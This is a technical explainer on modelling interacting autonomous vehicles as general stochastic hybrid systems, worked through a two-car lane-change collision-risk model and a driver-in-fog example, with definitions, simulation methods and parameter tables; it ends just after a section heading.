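# Modelling interacting autonomous vehicles as general stochastic hybrid systems: driving modes, awareness and intent

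## Background: vehicles that decide and move under uncertainty

A general stochastic hybrid system (GSHS) is a mathematical model of something that moves continuously and switches between distinct ways of behaving, with chance affecting both the motion and the switching. Engineers use such models to estimate the probability that a safety-critical system reaches an unsafe state, such as a collision between two aircraft or two cars. For a car, the continuous part is its motion, and the switching is between manoeuvres such as keeping lane, changing lane and turning back. Chance enters through the weather, other road users and reaction times.

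### Two cars and one gap

On a three-lane highway, one automated car drives in the right-hand lane and another in the left-hand lane, each with a vehicle in front and one behind. At some moment both automated cars start to move into a gap in the middle lane. Zaker, Blom and colleagues (2024) modelled this scene as a general stochastic hybrid system (GSHS) in *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness*. They call the cars ER and EL, for "ego, right" and "ego, left", where "ego" is the field's word for a vehicle under study.

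ER has situation awareness, which means only that part of its state represents the state of EL. Once the two cars are close enough, ER receives EL's position, heading and signalled manoeuvre. After a short reaction delay, it computes the time-to-collision (TTC), the time until the cars would touch if their present motion continued. If the TTC is ten seconds or less, ER returns to its own lane. EL has no awareness and does not react to ER. Both cars keep a constant forward speed of 20 metres per second and can steer but not brake. Zaker and colleagues chose the parameters so that the cars collide if ER also lacks awareness.

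The model is meant to produce a collision probability, which it could not do if it described only manoeuvres. ER would then be a diagram of five boxes (going straight, changing lane, aware of EL's lane change, returning, collided) with a probability on each arrow. Whether the cars touch depends on where each one is on a road with lanes 3.5 metres wide, on their headings, and on how many tenths of a second ER lost before it turned back. The diagram includes none of this, so the modeller would have to supply the probability on the arrow into "collided" by hand.

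Equations of motion alone have a different problem. They cannot represent an abandoned lane change without a mode or its equivalent. Each car turns its wheels in proportion to its distance from a target lateral position, with a second term to damp the sideways motion. When ER gives up the lane change, its target switches at once from the middle lane to the right-hand one. Writing that switch into the steering rule as a discontinuity would require a memory of which manoeuvre the car is making, because a car at the same position could be still entering the middle lane or on its way back. That memory would serve as a mode. *Safe Human-Inspired Mesoscopic Hybrid Automaton for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) arrives at the same construction from the study of human driving. It gives each driving situation its own control law and joins the laws in a hybrid automaton, a model with discrete states and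 separate equations of motion for each.

A GSHS adds probability to such an automaton in three places: the motion between jumps, the time of each jump, and the state after it. Manuela Bujorianu and John Lygeros set out this class of systems in the 2005 final report of HYBRIDGE, a European air traffic project, and again in a 2006 book chapter.

### The terms, applied to ER and EL

The *state* is everything needed at a given instant to continue the calculation. Zaker and colleagues use five numbers for each car: position along the road, position across it, heading, sideways speed, and yaw rate (how fast the heading changes). They add the *mode*, the discrete part of the state, which determines which equations of motion apply. ER has the five modes listed above. EL has three because it lacks awareness, so it can neither notice ER nor turn back.

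A *differential equation* gives the rate at which a quantity changes, as a function of the present state. For a car's position across the road, $y$, and leaving chance aside, it is

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = v_x \sin\vartheta + v_y \cos\vartheta,$$

where $v_x$ is the forward speed, $v_y$ the sideways speed and $\vartheta$ the heading relative to the road. At 20 metres per second, with a heading of 0.05 radians (a little under three degrees) and no sideways slip, the car moves across the road at one metre per second. It needs three and a half seconds to shift by one lane.

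*Brownian noise* adds a random push at every instant. Pushes over separate intervals are independent, and their sum over $t$ seconds follows a bell curve with mean zero and a standard deviation that grows as $\sqrt{t}$. An equation of motion with such a term is a stochastic differential equation. The coefficient in the lane-change model is 0.01, so over four seconds the noise alone would displace a car by about two centimetres. Zaker and colleagues add the noise directly to the position. This is a simplification, because it makes the path infinitely jagged, so the path strictly has no velocity. *Collision Risk Modeling of Air Traffic*, by Blom, Bakker and colleagues, uses Brownian terms for the effect of random wind on aircraft and avoids this problem by assuming that the noise affects position only through velocity.

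A *Poisson process* models sudden shocks as events that occur at random times with a fixed average rate, and the time already waited does not affect the time still to wait. ER and EL receive shocks at a rate of 0.5 per second, or one every two seconds on average. Each shock moves the car by a millionth of a metre, so the shocks have almost no effect in this model, but larger ones could represent potholes or gusts.

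A *jump rate* generalises the same idea to changes of mode. If the rate at some instant is $\lambda$, the probability of a jump within the next very short time $dt$ is $\lambda\,dt$, and $\lambda$ may depend on the state. ER's reaction delay works like this. Let $\eta$ be the time since ER detected that EL is changing lane. The delay distribution that Zaker and colleagues chose, a Rayleigh distribution with parameter $\mu_d = 0.6$ seconds, gives the rate

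$$\lambda(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{\mu_d^2},$$

which starts at zero and climbs steadily. The chance that ER has still not reacted is about 61% after 0.6 seconds and 14% after 1.2 seconds. (Zaker and colleagues call 0.6 seconds the mean delay. For the formula they write down it is the most likely delay, and the mean is about 0.75 seconds.) A jump of this kind, at a random time governed by a rate, is a *spontaneous* jump. A *forced* jump happens when the continuous state reaches a boundary: ER and EL enter the mode "collided" at the instant when ellipses around the two cars touch.

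The *Markov property* holds when the present state alone determines the probabilities of everything that comes next. A traffic model has this property only if its state includes enough information. For example, the rate at which ER reacts depends on elapsed time, so positions and modes are not enough, and Zaker and colleagues add a clock $\eta$ to the state. ER's continuous state then has ten numbers: five for its own motion, four for EL's and one for the clock. Bujorianu and Lygeros proved that a GSHS also has the *strong* Markov property, which means that the Markov property also holds at random moments, such as the first time two vehicles come within a given distance of each other. Blom and colleagues explain that one can therefore stop a batch of simulations at such a moment and restart from the states they have reached. Methods for estimating very small collision probabilities rely on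 this.

What one finally wants from the model is often a *reach probability*. Let $D$ be the set of all states in which the ellipses around ER and EL overlap, let $\tau$ be the first time the system enters $D$, and let $T$ be the end of the period of interest. The reach probability is

$$\gamma = P(\tau < T).$$

Asking only whether the cars can collide is of little use, because Brownian noise is unbounded and some unlikely sequence of disturbances can nearly always cause a collision. For the lane change, the estimated collision probability ranges from about two in ten thousand to about five in ten million, depending on how far away ER can detect EL. In *Reach Probability Estimation of Rare Events in Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Ma also describes the safety of a future air traffic design in terms of probability. The probability that the model's state reaches an unsafe set must stay low enough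 at the volume of traffic the design is meant to handle.

### From air traffic to the road

Aviation needed these models first. Reich's collision model for oceanic routes, published in 1964, treats each aircraft as a box and adds up the rate at which one box would enter the space of another. Blom and colleagues point out that this model does not adequately cover airspace where controllers watch traffic on radar and instruct crews. The outcome there depends on how people, procedures and equipment interact, and any of them can change state abruptly.

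Much of the theory came together in HYBRIDGE, a project that ran from January 2002 to December 2004 and delivered its final report in April 2005. It cost four million euros, of which the European Commission paid 2.4 million, and involved about fifty system theorists and mathematicians. Henk Blom of the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory, who later co-authored the lane-change model, coordinated it. In the CORDIS article *Mathematics penetrates mystery of air traffic safety*, Blom described the puzzle behind the project. Decades of small steps had made air traffic extremely safe, but nobody could explain why, so nobody could say how a larger change would affect safety. He was particularly worried that a pilot and a controller could understand a situation differently without either noticing. ER's representation of EL grew out of that concern.

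Blom and colleagues modelled two opposite streams of aircraft on parallel lanes at the same flight level, with modes for flying normally, drifting away from instructions and turning away from them. With lanes 20 kilometres apart, and with navigation and communication working, the expected number of collisions per encounter was about $2 \times 10^{-16}$ when both aircraft flew normally and about $2.6 \times 10^{-5}$ when at least one was drifting and neither was turning. The second situation arose in only 4.5 encounters out of 10,000 but, weighted by how often each occurs, it contributed more than ten million times as much risk as normal flight. A model of normal flight alone would therefore have missed almost all of the collision risk, however refined its equations.

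Bujorianu and Lygeros wanted a single class of models because each existing class left out some kinds of behaviour. Piecewise-deterministic Markov processes have random jumps, but the motion between jumps is free of noise. Switching diffusions have noisy motion, but their continuous state cannot jump when the mode does. An earlier class of stochastic hybrid systems allowed jumps only at boundaries. Different air traffic situations had required different classes, each with its own techniques, and an aborted landing caused by a runway obstruction required the general class. ER would also be hard to model with any of the three narrower classes, because it has noisy motion, a random reaction time, and a clock that must reset to zero when ER detects EL's manoeuvre.

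The models applied to aircraft grew large. In *Interacting Particle System-based Estimation of Reach Probability*, Blom, Ma and Bakker (2018) recall a GSHS of an advanced air traffic design from 2006 and 2007 with 490 discrete states and 28 continuous dimensions. Blom coordinated a second European project, on highly automated air traffic, which ran from 2007 to 2011 and ended with the report iFly (2012).

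Probabilistic models of interacting cars predate this line of work. Althoff, Stursberg and Buss (2008), in *Stochastic reachable sets of interacting traffic participants*, computed the future positions of road users with Markov chains, which they derived using methods from hybrid verification. In 2024, Zaker and colleagues applied the whole aviation approach to the lane change: the GSHS, the explicit representation of what one agent believes about another, and the simulation methods for rare collisions. Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, included this scenario, with the same parameters, among the benchmarks of a friendly competition between verification tools so that other groups can try their methods on it.

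In the aircraft example, the spacing that met the international safety target was about 24 kilometres. On the road, the centre lines of ER's and EL's lanes are seven metres apart, which leaves far less time to correct a late reaction or a misread signal.

### What the modeller has to settle

Building such a model for a new traffic scene requires deciding which modes to include. With too few, the model lacks the manoeuvre that causes or prevents the accident. But the numbers of modes multiply, so ER's five and EL's three already make fifteen pairs. The right number depends on the problem. *Expected String Stability of Human-Led Vehicle Platoons under Stochastic Communication Delays* (2026) models convoys in which vehicles transmit data to those behind them, with only two modes for each pair of neighbours: one in which the next transmission has yet to start, and one in which a message is on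 its way.

Each vehicle's state includes what it knows about the others. ER's state contains entries for EL, but EL's state contains none for ER. The entries can also be wrong or out of date. A model that gave both cars full and instant knowledge would make the road seem much safer than it is.

A vehicle also needs a way to learn what another vehicle intends to do. ER can tell from EL's flashing indicator that EL intends to change lanes, but human drivers do not always signal. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025), on planning the motion of tractor-trailers among human drivers, treats each driver's decision as a random choice from a finite list, with probabilities that may depend on the state of every vehicle in the scene.

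Finally, the modeller must decide whether the model should estimate a quantity or choose an action. Zaker and colleagues take the steering rule as given and estimate how often it leads to a collision. A motion planner chooses the vehicle's next action. These tasks need different computations and have different time limits. A risk estimate for a new design can run overnight, while a truck in moving traffic needs its next action almost immediately.

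## Defining the model and running it

Bujorianu and Lygeros, in *Toward a General Theory of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, define a GSHS by eight parts, which the HYBRIDGE report prints in full. These parts are easier to follow in an example that is smaller than ER and EL and has an exact answer. Ma and Blom (2023), in *Interacting Particle System based estimation of reach probability of General Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, model a driver who heads for a wall in dense fog at 20 metres per second. The wall comes into view at 120 metres, and after a random reaction delay the driver brakes at 4 metres per second squared.

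### The eight parts

- $\Theta$ is the set of modes. The driver in fog has five: driving on unaware, reacting, braking, stopped and crashed.
- $d(\theta)$ is the number of continuous variables in mode $\theta$. Ma and Blom use three throughout: a clock that starts when the wall comes into view, the position and the speed. The number may differ between modes, so a modeller could drop the speed once the car has stopped.
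- $X^\theta$ is the domain of mode $\theta$, an open set in which the continuous state can move while the mode lasts. For the unaware driver it contains every position more than 120 metres short of the wall. For the braking driver it contains every position short of the wall combined with every speed above zero.
- $f$ is the drift, the rate of change without noise. While the driver brakes, the position changes at the rate $v$ and the speed $v$ at $-4$ metres per second squared.
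- $g$ is the diffusion, a matrix that sets how strongly each source of Brownian noise pushes each variable.
- $\text{Init}$ is the probability distribution of the starting mode and state.
- $\lambda(\theta, x)$ is the jump rate. In the fog example it is zero except while the driver is reacting.
- $R$ is the jump measure. Given the mode and state just before a jump, it gives the probability of each possible mode and state just after.

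In the fog example, $R$ is deterministic. When the car reaches the point 120 metres from the wall, the mode changes to "reacting", the clock resets to zero, and position and speed stay the same. But $R$ can also be random. A driver who sees the wall might brake with probability 0.9 and swerve with probability 0.1, and an impact might leave the car with a random speed.

A forced jump occurs when the state reaches the boundary of $X^\theta$. *Uncertainty propagation of stochastic hybrid systems* (2024) uses a slightly different notation, in which each mode has a "guard" set and a jump is forced when the state enters it. This notation is often more natural for a car, because rules such as "give up if the time-to-collision is ten seconds or less" already define a guard set.

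### One execution, step by step

An execution is one random history of the system. To produce one:

1. Draw the starting mode and state from $\text{Init}$.
2. Hold the mode fixed and solve the stochastic differential equation
$$dx_t = f(\theta_t, x_t)\,dt + g(\theta_t, x_t)\,dW_t,$$
where $W_t$ is Brownian motion.
3. Stop when the state hits the boundary of $X^\theta$ or when a random event occurs at rate $\lambda$, whichever comes first.
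4. Draw the new mode and state from $R$, and go back to step 2.

Suppose the driver in fog starts 300 metres from the wall and there is no noise. After nine seconds the car has covered 180 metres, the wall comes into view, and a forced jump starts the reaction delay. If the delay lasts 1.2 seconds, a spontaneous jump then starts the braking with 96 metres left. Braking takes five seconds and 50 metres. When the speed reaches zero, a second forced jump puts the car in the mode "stopped", 46 metres short of the wall. The car avoids a crash if the delay is at most 3.5 seconds, the time in which the car covers the 70 metres not needed for braking.

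Let $t^*$ be the time at which the path would reach the boundary. For a given path, the probability that the mode has lasted beyond time $t$ is

$$F(t) = \mathbf{1}\{t < t^*\}\,\exp\left(-\int_0^t \lambda(\theta, x_s)\,ds\right).$$

The first factor drops from one to zero at the boundary. The exponential factor falls continuously, and falls faster where the rate is high.

On a computer, step 2 becomes a loop over small time steps $\Delta$. The Euler–Maruyama scheme adds $f\Delta$ to the state, plus $g$ times a normally distributed random number with variance $\Delta$. Ma and Blom use steps of 0.01 seconds, in which the car moves 20 centimetres. A noisy path can cross a boundary and return within a single step, and a program that checks only the end points would miss the crossing. Blom, Ma and Bakker (2018) therefore recommend filling in the step with a Brownian bridge, a random path that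 starts and ends at the two values already computed, and taking the hitting time from that path.

### Conditions for the model to make sense

The equation of motion must have exactly one solution from every starting state. Bujorianu and Lygeros ensure this by requiring $f$ and $g$ to be bounded and Lipschitz continuous. Lipschitz continuity means that their values at two states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the states. Taken literally, boundedness rules out any car model in which speed is a state variable without an upper limit, because the drift of the position is the speed. In another chapter of the HYBRIDGE report, Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom require only that a unique solution exists and stays finite at all finite times, which is true of ordinary vehicle models.

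The jump rate must be finite, and its integral along the path must be finite for at least a short time. $R$ must put the new state inside the domain of the new mode with probability one. The expected number of jumps in any finite period must also be finite. Mathematicians call a process that breaks this last rule "Zeno".

A traffic model can easily break the last two conditions. Suppose ER gave up its lane change when the time-to-collision fell to ten seconds and resumed it when the value rose back above ten. Noise would push the value back and forth across the threshold, and the mode would switch each time. The definition excludes such a model because the state just after each jump would lie on the boundary of the new domain instead of inside it. Separating the two thresholds solves the problem. For example, ER could give up at ten seconds and resume at twelve. Ma and Blom state a weaker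 non-Zeno condition, which requires each interval between jumps to have a positive expected length. This is not quite enough, since intervals of one second, half a second, a quarter and so on are all positive but fit infinitely many jumps into two seconds.

Bujorianu and Lygeros use their conditions to prove the strong Markov property, which step 4 of the execution needs because it restarts the process at a random time. Their proof treats the process as a "Markov string", a sequence of diffusion pieces that each have the strong Markov property. Jumps end the pieces, and $R$ joins them together. The joined process keeps the property if, when no jump has happened yet, the distribution of the remaining wait depends only on the present state. Boundary hits satisfy this condition because the time left to reach the boundary depends on where the car is now and how it moves from there. Random jumps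 satisfy it if $\lambda$ depends only on the state, as ER's clock ensures for its reaction delay.

### Turning random jumps into boundary hits

A program can handle spontaneous jumps with the same code as forced ones. Ma and Blom take the method from an earlier survey by Lygeros and Maria Prandini. They add one variable to the state, the "remaining local time" $q$. At the start and after every jump, the program draws $q$ from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Between jumps $q$ falls at the jump rate,

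$$\frac{dq_t}{dt} = -\lambda(\theta_t, x_t),$$

and the jump happens when $q$ reaches zero. This gives the right distribution because $q$ is still positive at time $t$ exactly when its starting value exceeded $\int_0^t \lambda\,ds$. An exponential variable with mean 1 exceeds a number $a$ with probability $e^{-a}$, so the probability of no jump is the exponential factor in $F(t)$.

The formal transformation adds one dimension to every mode, so each mode's domain becomes $X^\theta \times (0, \infty)$. The drift gains the entry $-\lambda$, and the diffusion gains a zero. The new jump measure draws the mode and state from $R$ as before and adds a new value of $q$. The transformed system has only forced jumps.

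With a constant rate $\lambda$, the jump comes at $t = q/\lambda$. The small shocks to ER and EL have a rate of 0.5 per second, so a draw of $q = 0.8$ puts the next shock 1.6 seconds away. For a Rayleigh reaction delay like ER's, the rate $t/\mu^2$ integrates to $t^2/(2\mu^2)$, so the jump comes at $t = \mu\sqrt{2q}$. The table compares this rule, for $\mu = 0.6$ seconds, with a constant rate of 1.33 per second. Both give a mean delay of about 0.75 seconds.

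| Draw of $q$ | Probability of a larger draw | Delay, constant rate | Delay, growing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.08 s | 0.27 s |
| 0.69 | 50% | 0.52 s | 0.71 s |
| 2 | 14% | 1.50 s | 1.20 s |
| 5 | 0.7% | 3.76 s | 1.90 s |

The constant rate produces more implausibly fast reactions and more very slow ones than the growing rate. The slow reactions matter for the driver in fog, because the car hits the wall if the delay exceeds 3.5 seconds. That requires a draw above 17.0 with the growing rate but only above 4.65 with the constant rate. The crash probability is therefore about four in a hundred million with the growing rate and nearly one in a hundred with the constant rate. Measuring only the average reaction time is not enough to choose between the two models.

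When the rate depends on a noisy path, no such formula is available, and the program subtracts $\lambda\Delta$ from $q$ at each step. Blom and colleagues describe an alternative called thinning. The program generates candidate jump times at a constant rate $\bar\lambda$ that $\lambda$ never exceeds, and accepts each candidate with probability $\lambda/\bar\lambda$. This keeps the original spontaneous jumps but requires a known upper limit on the rate. A Rayleigh rate has no upper limit of its own, because it grows for as long as the driver fails to react. In the fog example without noise, the crash sets the limit, since the car reaches the wall after six seconds, when the rate for $\mu = 0.6$ is about 17 per second.

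Knowing the extra variable $q$ would give partial information about when the next jump will happen, which the original process does not contain. If another car's steering rule could use ER's $q$, that car would respond to a reaction ER has not yet had. Ma and Blom therefore require $q$ to be unobservable to every other process that depends on the execution. Replacing $q$ with a new draw at any moment before the jump is also harmless, because the remaining part of an exponential variable has the same distribution as a new one. Splitting methods for rare collisions use this property when they restart simulated runs.

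In simulation, then, it is convenient to make every jump a forced one. For someone working with equations, spontaneous jumps are the easier kind. The central equation is that of the generator $\mathcal{L}$, which gives the expected rate of change of any smooth function $h$ of the mode and state. Bujorianu and Lygeros derive

$$\mathcal{L}h(x) = f\cdot\nabla h + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\left(g g^{\top}\nabla^2 h\right) + \lambda(x)\int \big(h(y) - h(x)\big)\,R(x, dy),$$

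where $x$ and $y$ now include the mode. The first two terms come from the motion, and the last is the rate of a spontaneous jump times the average change it brings. Forced jumps have no rate, so they do not appear in the formula at all. They enter through a side condition: on the boundary, $h(x)$ must equal the average of $h$ after the jump. *A unifying formulation of the Fokker-Planck-Kolmogorov equation for general stochastic hybrid systems* (2008) gives the same reason for why forced jumps make it harder to write an equation for how the probability density of the state evolves.

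### What simpler classes give up

Narrower classes have stronger theorems and require less computation, so the general class is not always the best choice. ER is useful for testing what each narrower class leaves out.

| Class | Motion between jumps | Jumps | What ER would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain in continuous time | none | random, at constant rates | position, and with it the collision |
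| Piecewise deterministic Markov process | without noise | random and at boundaries | Brownian noise |
| Markov switching diffusion | noisy | random changes of mode only, at rates independent of the continuous state | boundary jumps, the growing reaction rate, the resetting clock |
| Hybrid system with forced jumps only | noisy | at boundaries | the random reaction time, unless the modeller adds $q$ |
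| Discrete-time stochastic hybrid system | one random update per step | at the steps | whatever happens within a step |
| GSHS | noisy | random and at boundaries | none of these |

The piecewise deterministic process, which leaves out continuous noise, is the most attractive alternative for road traffic, where a car's path over a few seconds is fairly smooth and much of the uncertainty lies in what the driver does. Ma and Blom ran the fog example with and without noise, which shows how much leaving it out can matter. The position noise they added would by itself displace the car by about two metres in four seconds. With $\mu = 0.9$ seconds, it raised the crash probability by a third, from $5.2 \times 10^{-4}$ to about $6.8 \times 10^{-4}$. With $\mu = 0.6$ seconds, it nearly tripled the probability, from $4.1 \times 10^{-8}$ to about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. Noise that has little effect on the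 probability of a moderately rare crash can therefore dominate that of a very rare one. The position noise in the lane-change model is a hundred times weaker, so leaving it out would probably change the crash probability much less.

For air traffic, Bujorianu and Lygeros recommend switching diffusions to model overtaking in airspace without controllers, and piecewise deterministic processes to model the handover of an aircraft between control sectors. Ma and Blom describe a series of increasingly general models, from the Markov switching diffusion to the GSHS. The first step lets the jump rate depend on the continuous state, the next lets that state jump too, and the last adds boundaries. Each step makes it harder to prove that a unique solution exists and that numerical schemes converge to it, so a modeller who needs these guarantees has a reason to choose a less general model.

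A related formulation writes the whole process, including jumps, as a stochastic differential equation driven by a Poisson random measure. According to *Bisimulation Relations Between Automata* (2010), it needs the same number of continuous variables in every mode, whereas a GSHS does not. This requirement restricts vehicle models little, since an unused variable can stay constant. The formulation's advantage is its established semimartingale property, which makes the standard tools of stochastic calculus available.

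A discrete-time model specifies a distribution for the next mode and state given the present ones, but not what happens in between. This makes it much easier to calculate probabilities on a grid of states. But with a step of half a second, ER's reaction delay can only be a multiple of half a second, and if ER and EL each drift towards the other at one metre per second, they get a metre closer in a single step. A simulated GSHS also advances in steps, but its step is a numerical setting, which the user can halve to see whether the answer changes. In a discrete-time model the step is part of the model, so halving it means specifying new transition probabilities.

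### Several vehicles, one process

To combine ER and EL, the modeller pairs their modes and places their continuous states end to end:

$$\theta = (\theta^{ER}, \theta^{EL}), \qquad x = (x^{ER}, x^{EL}), \qquad \lambda(\theta, x) = \lambda^{ER}(\theta, x) + \lambda^{EL}(\theta, x).$$

The drifts stack in the same way, and so do the diffusion matrices, with separate columns for independent noise sources. ER contributes ten continuous variables and EL five, so the joint state has fifteen, or sixteen with a shared $q$. At most nine of the fifteen pairs of modes can occur, because both cars enter "collided" together.

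The rates add up because the next jump is whichever car's random event occurs first. The jump belongs to ER with probability $\lambda^{ER}/(\lambda^{ER} + \lambda^{EL})$. The joint jump measure then applies ER's own rule to ER's part of the state and leaves EL's part, including its clocks, unchanged. Likewise, a jump by EL must not reset ER's clocks. Otherwise ER would have to restart its reaction every time EL changed mode, and the model would overstate ER's delay. The program may, however, draw a new $q$ after every jump of either car, since the exponential distribution has no memory.

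Some events involve both cars at once. In the HYBRIDGE report, Stefan Strubbe and Arjan van der Schaft model these with active and passive transitions. One component makes an active transition and broadcasts a label, and any component that has a matching passive transition in its current mode jumps at the same instant. A component without one is unaffected. In road traffic, a car that switches on its indicator would make the active transition, and each car able to detect the signal would make a passive one. Strubbe and van der Schaft prove that joining two of their processes, which have no Brownian noise, gives another process of the same class. The joined process can still leave some choices open, such as which of two permitted transitions happens first. It then has no definite probabilities until the modeller adds a "scheduler", a rule that assigns them.

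For models with noise, Everdij and Blom use an extension of Petri nets, which are diagrams in which tokens move between places through transitions. Each token carries continuous values that follow a stochastic differential equation while the token stays in its place. The modeller draws a small net for each component of each agent, such as a pilot or a navigation system, and then joins the nets through connections that never change the number of tokens in any net, so an analyst can revise the pilot's net without redrawing the aircraft's. Everdij and Blom proved that any such net can be represented as a GSHS and vice versa, so models built piece by piece also have the strong Markov property.

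That property belongs to the joint process and not to ER alone, because the rate at which ER reacts is zero until EL is close enough and is changing lane. With the same position, speed and mode, ER can have quite different futures depending on where EL is. Adding a copy of EL's state to ER removes most of this dependence, but not all of it. In the model by Zaker and colleagues, the copy holds EL's position, heading and sideways speed, but the equations that update it also use EL's actual yaw rate and steering angle. Neither is among ER's ten variables, so even the enlarged ER depends on something outside itself. EL does not react to ER, so it would be a Markov process on its own until a collision.

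Detecting a collision also requires the joint state, because a collision happens when the ellipses around the two real cars touch, regardless of where ER believes EL to be. A program that stops and restarts a simulated run must therefore save the states of both cars and ER's clock. A modeller can use the same test to decide which other vehicles to include. The state omits the cars ahead of and behind ER and EL, and the process remains Markov only because neither ER nor EL responds to them. If ER could brake for the car in front, the state would also have to include that car's position and speed.

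## Choosing the modes and the equations of motion

The lane-change model consists of a graph of modes for each car, five equations of motion that both cars share, and about twenty parameters. The graph determines which manoeuvres can follow one another, and the equations determine how long each one takes.

### The two graphs

Zaker and colleagues pair each manoeuvre with the state of the car's indicators, so a mode specifies both what the car is doing and what it is signalling to others.

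| Mode | ER's indicator | EL's indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Going straight | off | off |
| Changing lane | left | right |
| Aware that the other car is changing lane | left | (no such mode) |
| Returning to its own lane | right | (no such mode) |
| Collided | irrelevant | irrelevant |

Every car in this model signals its lane changes, and none signals without changing lane. Adding the pair "changing lane, indicator off" would cover drivers who forget to signal, but ER could then no longer rely on the signal to learn what EL intends.

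The arrows of ER's graph are as follows.

| From | To | Trigger | Kind of jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going straight | Changing lane | a fixed moment arrives | forced |
| Changing lane | Aware | ER knows that EL is signalling right, and ER's reaction delay ends | spontaneous |
| Changing lane, or aware | Going straight | the car reaches the centre line of the middle lane | forced |
| Aware | Returning | the time-to-collision is ten seconds or less | forced |
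| Returning | Going straight | the car is back at its original position across the road | forced |
| A driving mode | Collided | the ellipses around the two cars touch | forced |
| Any driving mode | The same mode | a small shock, at 0.5 per second | spontaneous |

EL has the same arrows except those that involve "aware" and "returning".

In a program, a forced jump at a fixed time requires a clock in the state. The simplest way to avoid this is to start both cars in "changing lane". The fixed time also comes only once, so ER never makes a second attempt after returning.

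To find the time-to-collision, ER extends each car's direction of travel as a straight line, finds where the lines cross, and calculates the time to reach that point. As printed, the procedure checks that each car would reach the crossing point at some future time, but not that they would reach it at the same time. ER may therefore turn back from a car that would have passed safely ahead of it.

The collision ellipses enclose a car 4.5 metres long and 1.6 metres wide. The model counts two cars driving side by side as collided when their centres are 2.28 metres apart, although there are still 67 centimetres between their sides. The published graph has collision arrows for both of EL's driving modes but for only three of ER's four. A car can be hit in any mode, so anyone who programs the model should add the missing arrow.

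### Five equations for each car

With $x$ and $y$ for the position along and across the road, $\vartheta$ for the heading, $v_y$ for the sideways speed and $\omega$ for the yaw rate, each car obeys

$$\begin{aligned}
dx &= (v_x\cos\vartheta - v_y\sin\vartheta)\,dt + \varepsilon_1\,dP + \varepsilon_2\,dW,\\
dy &= (v_x\sin\vartheta + v_y\cos\vartheta)\,dt + \varepsilon_1\,dP + \varepsilon_2\,dW,\\
d\vartheta &= \omega\,dt,\\
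dv_y &= \left(\frac{F_f\cos u + F_r}{m} - v_x\omega\right)dt,\\
d\omega &= \frac{L_f F_f\cos u - L_r F_r}{I_z}\,dt.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $P$ counts the shocks, $W$ is Brownian motion, $u$ is the steering angle of the front wheels, $m$ is the car's mass, and $I_z$ measures its resistance to being turned. $L_f$ and $L_r$ are the distances from the centre of gravity to the front and rear wheels.

$F_f$ and $F_r$ are the sideways forces on the front and rear tyres. A tyre produces such a force when it points in a slightly different direction from the one in which it travels. The difference is the slip angle, and in the linear tyre model the force is proportional to it:

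$$F_f = -C\left(\frac{v_y + L_f\omega}{v_x} - u\right), \qquad F_r = -C\,\frac{v_y - L_r\omega}{v_x}.$$

The force of a real tyre levels off as the slip angle grows, so the linear model suits gentle manoeuvres better than emergency swerves.

The steering rule is

$$u = K_p\,(y_d - y) - K_d\,\frac{dy}{dt},$$

where $y_d$ is the target position across the road.

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Forward speed $v_x$ | 20 m/s |
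| Lane width | 3.5 m |
| Mass $m$; resistance to turning $I_z$ | 2,000 kg; 2,000 kg m² |
| Tyre stiffness $C$, front and rear | 60,000 N per radian |
| $L_f$ and $L_r$ | 2 m each |
| Steering gains $K_p$ and $K_d$ | 0.0015 and 0.01 |
| Shock size $\varepsilon_1$ and rate | 0.000001 m; 0.5 per second |
| Diffusion $\varepsilon_2$ | 0.01 |
| Reaction delay parameter | 0.6 s |
| Time-to-collision threshold | 10 s |

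The steering rule uses $dy/dt$, which does not exist for a path with Brownian noise. A program that estimated it by dividing the change in $y$ by a time step of 0.01 seconds would get random errors of about 0.1 metres per second, and smaller steps would make the errors larger. The rule should instead use only the smooth part of the motion, $v_x\sin\vartheta + v_y\cos\vartheta$.

The noise is weak, spreading a car's position by about two centimetres in five seconds, and its terms are not indexed by vehicle. If they are read literally, the noise would move ER and EL equally at the same time and leave the distance between them unchanged. A program should therefore give each car its own noise.

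### How the lane change unfolds

The parameters imply a very slow lane change. At the start, 3.5 metres from the target, the steering rule turns the wheels by only 0.3 degrees. For this car, a steering angle $u$ soon produces a sideways acceleration of $v_x^2u/(L_f+L_r) = 100u$ metres per second squared. Combining this with the steering rule shows that the remaining distance $e$ to the target approximately obeys

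$$\ddot e + \dot e + 0.15\,e = 0.$$

After the first two seconds or so, $e$ shrinks by about 17% per second. The car is halfway across after five seconds and nine tenths of the way after fourteen. Without noise it would never reach the centre line, so it would never leave the mode "changing lane". Noise carries it to the line after roughly half a minute, once the remaining distance is down to a few centimetres. It would be better to end the manoeuvre when the car is within, say, 20 centimetres of the centre line.

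The steady shrinkage also keeps the time-to-collision at about 5.5 seconds if both cars start level and at the same moment, because the distance between them and the speed at which they approach each other fall in proportion. In the published runs, ER detects EL four to five seconds after the start, when the two are between 3.6 and 4.0 metres apart sideways. The time-to-collision is then well under the ten-second threshold, so ER would leave "aware" as soon as it entered it. The definition of a GSHS does not allow this, because a jump must end inside the domain of the new mode. The remedy is to let the jump measure send ER straight from "changing lane" to "returning" when the time-to-collision is ten seconds or less, and to "aware" otherwise.

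The same arithmetic shows that the collision risk in this model depends mainly on the longest reaction delays and hardly at all on the noise in the motion. Closing from the detection distance to 2.28 metres takes 2.5 to 3.1 seconds, depending on the detection range. The probability that a Rayleigh delay with parameter 0.6 seconds exceeds these times is between one and two in ten thousand for 2.5 seconds and about two in a million for 3.1 seconds. The simulations by Zaker and colleagues gave collision probabilities of about two in ten thousand and five in ten million. The rough calculation leaves out the noise and the time ER needs to change direction, yet it is never wrong by much more than a factor of four.

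The result also depends on what the model leaves out. With a fixed forward speed, neither car can slow down or speed up to avoid danger. Without the surrounding cars in the equations, the gap in the middle lane has no defined length, and ER can always return to its own lane. Comparison with real traffic is needed to determine how far such omissions distort the result.

### Modes listed by an expert

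A vehicle model does not always need modes. In the benchmark collection of Abate and colleagues, the standard autonomous-vehicle problem is to compute a control law for a model with seven continuous variables and no discrete states.

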